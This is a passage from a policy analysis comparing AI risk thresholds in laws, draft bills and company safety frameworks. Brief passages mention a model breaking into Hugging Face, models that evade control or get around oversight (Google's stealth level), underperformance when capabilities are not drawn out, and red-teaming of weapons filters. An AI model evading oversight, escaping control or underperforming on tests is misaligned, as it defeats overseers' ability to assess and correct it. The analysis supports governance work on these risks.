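The table shows that respondents agreed that some level of risk should count as unacceptable, but had no collective view on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should stay off the market. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of a collective view mainly to unreliable risk estimates. People who distrust an estimate are unlikely to want a rule that acts on it automatically. Respondents were more willing to stop a model because of its capabilities. They agreed fairly strongly (1.27) that a developer should pause if a model crosses a "red line", which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever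 the safeguards.

Respondents rated expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) almost equally as ways to choose a risk threshold, yet they also tended to doubt that limits from other industries apply to AI (0.82). None of the 98 statements proposed a figure, so the survey can't show whether these people would tolerate a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a poll in which 65 percent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but that result doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

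The survey has other weaknesses. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have suggested that they are. Some of the agreement may also come from ambiguous wording. "Thresholds should be future-proof" scored 1.47, but a respondent could take it to mean that a threshold should survive technological change or that regulators should update it often, which are nearly opposite ideas. The answers date from 2024, before most of the laws and all of the incidents that now dominate the debate.

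### The dispute over compute

Respondents to the consultation disagreed most about whether some thresholds should rest on training compute. Nineteen said compute is a proxy for capability that lets a regulator assess a system early, and 12 liked that it is quantifiable. But 25 objected that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that any number soon goes out of date. One warned that setting the number too high would make the threshold "a decorative measure". Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds alongside other kinds, four strongly opposed them, and only three thought them sufficient by themselves.

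Much of this dispute disappears when coverage thresholds are separated from action thresholds. The survey's respondents firmly agreed that nobody should use compute alone to judge a risk unacceptable (1.20), which would make it an action threshold. They mildly favoured using compute to select systems for closer study (0.68), which would make it a coverage threshold. Private-sector respondents leaned against even that, averaging −0.17 compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The gap may not hold in a larger sample, because only about 25 respondents were from the private sector, but it would not be surprising, since they are the most likely to face scrutiny.

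Lawmakers have mostly kept compute as a first filter and added financial thresholds to exempt small companies. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals to governments, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that a capability threshold could then make sense.

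The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies more heavily on financial thresholds. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but hadn't yet sold anything would escape those duties, although it would fall under Anthropic's rule. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

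### What the laws in force require

Three questions help in comparing the laws: what harm they name, what somebody has to measure, and what follows from the measurement.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" very broadly. The term covers significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act sets no threshold in deaths or euros. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

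The requirement for measurable thresholds comes from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must write acceptance criteria stating when it will treat the risk as low enough to go ahead. For the main dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), the criteria must be measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. A developer in OpenAI's position, with a model already in the highest of its published cyber levels, would have to add a higher one.

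The Code also requires the developer to set a safety margin that allows for tests that understate a model's ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add protection, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

Of these legal texts, the Code comes closest to matching the five parts of the nitrate rule, but it leaves nearly all the specifics to the developer. The developer defines the tiers, chooses the size of the margin and justifies both to the European Commission. Two signatories could accept very different amounts of risk and both comply, as long as the Commission found each justification good enough.

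California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines harm more specifically but has looser requirements for measurement. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. They must also follow the framework and report critical incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to halt a model.

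Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this restraint in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They present it as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and has the state check their claims. This approach resembles starting with principles and moving to rules later, and the dilemma is a respectable reason to leave the acceptable level of risk undefined for a few years.

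The approach produces useful evidence only if companies disclose the thresholds they actually use to make decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. There may be an innocent reason for having two documents, since legal filings and internal policies are written for different readers. But outsiders would have to compare both to learn what level of risk the company accepts.

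New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophe but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are therefore spreading from state to state, although nobody seems to have derived them from a risk that the public agreed to bear.

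### The same figures in Congress

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, after Politico reported on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a regime much like California's, with safety plans, public reports and protection for whistleblowers. The bill would add regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

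The draft uses the state figures to limit when the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts, the risk would have to be foreseeable and close at hand, and the harm would have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

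According to amuseonx, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk and undergo yearly audits of whether they follow them. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That question is harder and more useful than whether a company has followed its own framework. But if the bill doesn't define "acceptable", each licensed organisation would have to decide what it means, and two organisations might decide differently.

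| Text | Status in late 2026 | Numbers that decide coverage | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | 10^25 operations | Tiers that each developer writes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California in force; New York from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | No number halts a model; 50 casualties or $1 billion defines the risks to assess |
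| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | In the June framework, 10^25 operations plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | For the strictest duties, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer's own thresholds; emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk |

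Baker Botts counted Anthropic's draft among several competing proposals before Congress in November. The majority leader of the Senate, John Thune, has been working on another with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Ranking dangers by severity without probability can put them in the wrong order. For example, one hypothetical model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, while another is practically certain to help with ten separate attacks a year that kill 20 people each. The expected death toll is 10 a year for the first model and 200 for the second. California's definition covers the first if a judge considers 1 in 1,000 a material risk, but it can never cover the second, because no single attack kills more than 50 people.

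This is defensible. Criminal law and lawsuits already deal with attacks that kill 20 people, so a law about catastrophes should perhaps not cover them. Existing law is much less useful after a pandemic, when there may be no company left that could pay the damages. But a definition drawn for that reason shouldn't also be used to measure how dangerous a model is.

The two limits don't match each other very well either. A billion dollars divided among 50 people is $20 million each. At the £1.65 million per death that British safety inspectors used, 50 deaths come to about £83 million. By that standard, the damage limit is several times looser than the casualty limit. American agencies put a higher value on a life, which would narrow the gap. A cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would not count as a catastrophe under California's definition.

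The larger gap is the lack of a numerical probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes fanciful risks, but it could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. The British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. A legislature could copy the form of that rule without copying the number, which the British regulator warned against applying to other hazards.

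Legislators have understandably not named a probability, since nobody can estimate it well and a politician who named one would seem to be licensing deaths. Even the severity figure has attracted that charge. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics say the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Strictly speaking, the figure determines when a court may step in, not how many deaths are acceptable. But if a court can step in only above 50 deaths, people will reasonably ask what happens when fewer people die.

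Anthropic's draft leaves out the probability, so a judge would have to decide what counts as imminent. The British limit for accidents that kill 50 people is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths over the coming year is five times that limit, for 200 times as many deaths, but a judge might still not find it imminent because the deaths would almost certainly not happen that year.

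### The power to stop a model

Critics of Anthropic's draft say that the figures are too high, that the conditions are too narrow, and that the company wrote the rules for itself.

The first complaint is the hardest to assess. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that leading AI laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or damage over $1 billion. The clause could still apply, because it concerns a risk and not a past loss. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the damage was far below $1 billion, but lawyers could argue at length about whether a model that can do this poses a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage.

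The complaint about narrowness is stronger. Anthropic's June framework listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, the fourth being automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. The draft bill's halting clause includes only three. The framework also offered lawmakers the option of letting an agency seek to stop a developer from deploying further models if the developer had failed to publish its risk reports, or if its outside evaluator had lacked enough time or access. That option treats a failure to measure like a bad result, as the nitrate rule does with a missing sample. Under the draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, a court could not halt a model for missing paperwork alone.

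Anthropic wrote the clause, but the figures came from a state legislature, and Anthropic changed their function. In California, companies have to plan for and report on a risk of 50 casualties. In the draft, the government can halt a model only if the model poses such a risk. A high figure is reasonable for reporting, where it keeps companies from filing reports about minor matters, but it is much more restrictive as a condition for halting a model.

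There is still a serious case for keeping the power to suspend models narrow. Stopping a model can cut off many people who use it for harmless work, and an official with broad discretion could punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic suggests that an agency should have to go to court, act only on listed violations and hold equally capable models to the same standard. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the order would lapse if a court didn't uphold it. Under the draft, no other federal department or agency could suspend a model. Anthropic may have had its own experience in mind in the autumn, since The News International reports that American export restrictions cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July 2026.

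Amuseonx argues that if only three firms qualify to inspect models and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage amounts to a ban that falls hardest on new companies. A power that can be used only in emergencies avoids that problem, because nobody needs permission to release an ordinary model.

These arguments support the narrow clause as the top tier of a scale, but not having so little underneath it. The draft seems to have no step between publishing a report and facing a judge over an imminent catastrophe at which an outsider could make a developer strengthen its safeguards. A water system operator, by contrast, has to sample more often once nitrate reaches half the limit. The draft is also slow for something meant for emergencies. It would give an evaluator three days to report an imminent risk of mass death, while the water operator has one day to warn its customers about nitrate.

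The missing steps matter more because the draft bill would preempt, or override, some state laws. In June, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only with a rigorous federal regime, and only for functions such as testing and reporting that the regime expressly took over. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This roughly matches the scope Anthropic proposed in June, so the company can claim to be consistent on that point, but the regime is harder to call rigorous.

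### Speed limits and a ban

Six weeks after the draft became public, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first.

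The last principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This resembles the paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues derive from a tolerated risk. Its effect would depend largely on who set the pairs and whether they started from a tolerated risk or from what the companies could already do.

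Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a different sort of threshold, a possible speed limit under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The length of the wait is easy to measure, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is, and its effect depends on how fast the rest of the work goes.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model, or about three generations a year. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, which allows fewer than two generations a year. If AI then does most of the work and building takes 30 days, the cycle falls to 120 days and the developer is back to three generations a year, even with the wait. The wait limits the developer to about four generations a year (or six, with a 60-day wait) however fast building gets, but it doesn't limit how much more capable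 each generation can be.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said the proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. The arithmetic partly supports his view. A fixed waiting period would do more good if specific tests had to be completed during it and a bad result extended it.

Anthropic has also slowed its own development slightly by postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It moved over 100 staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that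 no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if safety hasn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic has given up real time, but it hasn't set a threshold, because it alone decides how much progress is enough.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. He pointed out that the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft, which does almost nothing the essay recommends. The essay also departs from the draft on state law. As quoted by thezvi, the essay says a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and states should be free to go further in most areas. As a test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

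Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. They say companies would carry on dangerously, but with official approval. If they are right, choosing a better threshold wouldn't help, because the measurements used to apply it would still be unreliable.

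The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The ban is a red line in the survey's sense because no safeguard would make such a system acceptable, so nobody would have to estimate a probability. But somebody would still have to determine whether a system is forbidden. Models already beat most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so a court would need to know how many tasks count and which humans to compare the models with. The temporary pause is easier to enforce because a regulator could define it by compute and accept that it catches some harmless models.

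### A common hazard scale

The state laws and the EU's Code let developers write their own tiers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would have the government write them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

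The proposal draws on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by comparing how much of each radioactive material they hold with published quantities, so two inspectors who weigh the same material should get the same category. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes for laboratories, depend more on judgement. A laboratory considers how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, and the level determines the equipment and working practices required.

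An AI scale would have to resemble biosafety levels, because a dangerous capability can't be weighed. Such a scale can work, since laboratories use biosafety levels every day. But biologists usually know which microbe they are handling and what it has done to people before. A new model has no such history, and its developer may still be finding out what it can do after the release.

Six months also looks short. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about two years to get from a first attempt at a new rating system to a working one, even with decades of reactor records. Real incidents, including several in 2026, could help calibrate the levels for cyberattacks and loss of control. There are no such incidents to use for weapons of mass destruction, so those levels would be based on expert judgement and experiments.

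An early, provisional scale could still be useful. It would let outsiders compare developers, which they can't do properly while each company defines its own levels, and the agencies could revise it as evidence came in. China is moving towards grading risks too. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, a national standards committee, has an appendix of principles for doing so. But a hazard scale ranks dangers and assigns protection to each rank. Unless the American agencies also state how much risk may remain once that protection is in place, developers and examiners will have to guess, and they will probably guess differently.

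## Reviews of the thresholds in company safety frameworks

Until a government publishes hazard levels for AI, outside examiners have to judge developers by the levels set in the developers' own safety frameworks. Several groups have reviewed these frameworks closely and found the same main weakness: the companies say fairly clearly which abilities worry them, but hardly ever say how much risk they will accept.

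### One danger, three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but was still rating models High or Critical in November, according to CNA.

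All three frameworks have a threshold for biological weapons, so they are easiest to compare on that risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces OpenAI's wording.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Manage catastrophic risks so that the benefits of its models exceed their costs | Track and prepare for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm | Address severe risks from high-impact capabilities |
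| Tiers | Four separate thresholds, with no common scale | High and Critical | Tracked and critical levels, with an alert threshold below each critical level |
| Biological threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
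| Indicator | No test named in advance | Capability evaluations, with no score stated | "Early warning evaluations" and expert judgement, with no score stated |
| Response | Keep filters, customer vetting and security at least as strong as they are now | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security during development | Safeguards, a written safety case and internal approval before release |

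Because the companies word their thresholds differently, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a new model would enable a biology student to make a known agent that could kill 200 people. OpenAI's High level seems to cover this, since the student is a novice and the threat is known. Anthropic's threshold probably doesn't, because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Under Google's framework, the model might reach only the tracked level, for "significant but not severe" harm, though Google doesn't put a number on either word. In California's law, 200 deaths in one incident is four times the threshold for a catastrophe. Anthropic says it deals with such legal definitions in separate documents.

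Each company also needs a baseline, since a model's help is measured against what people could do without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023. Koessler and colleagues had warned that a company could excuse its own model by counting its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, and a baseline fixed in the past prevents that.

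At Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a careless competitor doesn't change the threshold but can weaken the duty attached to it. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must first say so publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic won't commit to its own recommendations for the industry unless others follow them too.

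### An alarm that Google can reset

Google's scale is the closest of the three to the nitrate rule, which requires extra sampling at half the limit. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach a critical level before the next scheduled assessment, so Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If models are improving too quickly for the safety margin, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

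Google may also move the alert after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be sensible when the alert was set to go off far too early. But it is like changing the colour of a white or yellow rating, which nuclear regulators forbid their managers to do. Google could keep its flexibility and still satisfy outsiders by publishing the old alert, the new one and the test result that prompted the change.

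In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment, which may have left lesser dangers without a threshold. The April 2026 edition added two lower, "tracked" levels, one for weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight. A model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control, so the definition itself is precautionary. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

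Google also explains some of its trade-offs, so readers who disagree can respond to its reasoning. It grades the protection of model files on a scale based on one from RAND, a research organisation. It recommends level 2+ for models that cross its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. It concedes that governments with large resources might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it doesn't think a level above 2+ would justify the harm to innovation, because defenders can use AI too.

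### Why the scales changed

OpenAI's first scale graded the risk remaining after safeguards. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the rule that OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI cut the scale to High, for capabilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that open new ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this as a clarification, with two thresholds that each lead to specific commitments. Removing the tiers that triggered no action did make the scale clearer, but OpenAI also stopped grading the risk that remained after safeguards. It now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness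 Framework*, objects that OpenAI never stated how much assurance that takes and had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had a Critical model less than a year and a half later.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite came after the model had neared the Critical cyber threshold, and that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. Few safeguards have a published overhead figure, and this one suggests why a developer might prefer to decide on safeguards case by case.

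OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved in opposite directions on persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which it still calls exploratory. Neither company has published measurements that would show which decision was right.

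Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a more demanding one for what the whole industry should do. In a list of complaints about the company that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic has abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk.

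Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is stronger the safer Anthropic is than its competitors. Suppose that four careless developers each add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and that a careful fifth adds 1 in 10,000 (these figures are invented). If the fifth stops, the total falls only from 4.1 to 4 in 1,000, so stopping would be a mistake if it made the other four more than 2.5 percent more dangerous. If all five were equally dangerous, the others would have to become more than 25 percent more dangerous for stopping to do more harm than good. Every company can believe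 that it is the safest, so Anthropic could support its case by publishing an estimate of its own share of the risk.

The stated aim also changed. "Acceptable levels" implied an upper limit on risk, although Anthropic never gave one. Under the new policy, Anthropic explains in regular Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. As British safety regulators warned, such a comparison sets no upper limit. The industry column still aims to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow that column unilaterally.

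Anthropic now publishes goals with dates. One was to build an internal method of breaking through its own chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target of January 2027 and records that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing its method with bounties it had run from April to September. This is one of the more measurable commitments in any of the documents because the bounty hunters provide a standard that Anthropic doesn't control, although Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

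Frequent revision makes the thresholds in company frameworks hard to follow. Anthropic has published nine editions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google published four in 23 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*), although the newest includes a change log.

### Marks out of a hundred

For its 2025 comparison, METR sorted passages from twelve companies' policies under nine headings and recorded which policies addressed each. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe protection for model files. Nine contain capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's). Nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

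Only seven policies express an intention to draw out a model's full capability when testing it. This gap may matter more than the missing thresholds, because a model can test below almost any capability threshold if the company doesn't try hard to draw out what it can do. But METR records only whether a policy includes an element, so a vague promise counts the same as a firm one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgements. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion, which they called the peer ceiling.

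| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The score a company could reach by adopting the best practices of all the others is more informative than the companies' actual scores. In governance, most of what SaferAI wants is already in place at one company or another, so the rest could copy it, for instance by appointing a senior executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have had for decades. In risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance and deriving thresholds from it, a company that adopted every good practice available would still score only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Most thresholds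 rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.

These marks need careful interpretation. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the framework and the review. A company that disagrees with the framework's approach will score badly however carefully it manages risk. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the overall percentages, because anyone can check it by looking for a number.

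The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared eight companies on how they set a risk tolerance and turned it into something usable. The institute found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The 2025 editions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had mostly qualitative thresholds. The institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds.

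Meta had the simplest response rule. Depending on which of three tiers a model reached, Meta would release it, withhold it, or stop developing it. A model reached the top tier if it could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario. If Meta counts competitors' models when judging uniqueness, two equally dangerous models could each keep the other out of the top tier.

### Numbers without an objective

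xAI was the exception, with numerical thresholds in its framework of August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. They also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure.

These thresholds are easy to check, but it's hard to say what they achieve. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one phrasing may refuse similar ones, but an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can keep using it. Whether one answer matters depends on the question. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass the other test, though few people would choose that as a standard for honesty.

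The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI had tied neither number to a particular threat or to particular safeguards. The framework gives no basis for choosing 1 in 20 over 1 in 50. As with the railway rule that set a precise distance from the track, the purpose is not stated. Still, xAI's critics can say exactly what they object to, which is harder with a phrase like "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

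### Five times faster, for several months

The largest developers set a numerical threshold for one danger, AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the usual time and keeps this up for several months.

Both tests would be met late. If "several" months means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the old pace before the second test was met, even if progress sped up only fivefold. People would then have to devise safeguards for models that far beyond the ones they had studied. The first test could be met earlier, but only once a model was better at research than the people checking it.

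Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress multiplies the effective computing power behind the best models by 9, counting both larger machines and better algorithms. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to automated research, and it counts even if Anthropic only expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A test that measured only past progress could not have been met yet.

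A lower threshold gives more warning but is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 5 to 14 months or so (95 percent confidence interval). With that much uncertainty, a fivefold acceleration would probably be detectable, but a doubling might not be. Much recent progress also comes from later stages of training, where measurements are worse. OpenAI's threshold has further problems because the company hasn't defined a generation, said how many months are "several" or named a test for a superhuman scientist.

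One proposal would replace both of OpenAI's tests with a limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Under the proposal, development would halt when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference would accept.

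The two-month limit is arbitrary, but if horizons double every three and a half months, a one-month limit would bring the halt forward by only three and a half months. Measuring a two-month horizon is the harder problem, because it requires many tasks that take skilled people about two months, and somebody has to find out how long people really take on them. A model that succeeds at long programming tasks half the time may or may not speed up research, which depends on ideas, computing power and how many people check the results. Task length would therefore work better as an early trigger for outside review than as the only condition for a halt.

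The case for an independent body is stronger than the case for any particular number. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, it used outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-improvement. Outsiders can help assess self-improvement too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions a METR finding from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is about the threshold Anthropic had set.

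### Reasons for staying vague

Developers defend qualitative thresholds mainly by arguing that the science is young. According to METR, Microsoft says such thresholds offer flexibility across different models and contexts. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. Google says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because the threats may have changed by then.

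These reasons are reasonable, but they support setting provisional numbers at least as well as setting none. The nuclear regulator's staff also had no risk model for emergency drills, but they set a threshold and planned to revisit it. A developer could similarly state which test result would currently lead it to treat a model as dangerous, and publicly revise the figure if the test proved too easy.

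Secrecy is easier to justify in biology, where a list of the exact steps that a model mustn't help with would be useful to an attacker. In 2025 Anthropic kept such a list and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Meta withheld the details of its threat scenarios for similar reasons. This risk justifies keeping the list from the public, but not from a regulator. It is also little reason to withhold the probability of harm that a company accepts, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from that figure.

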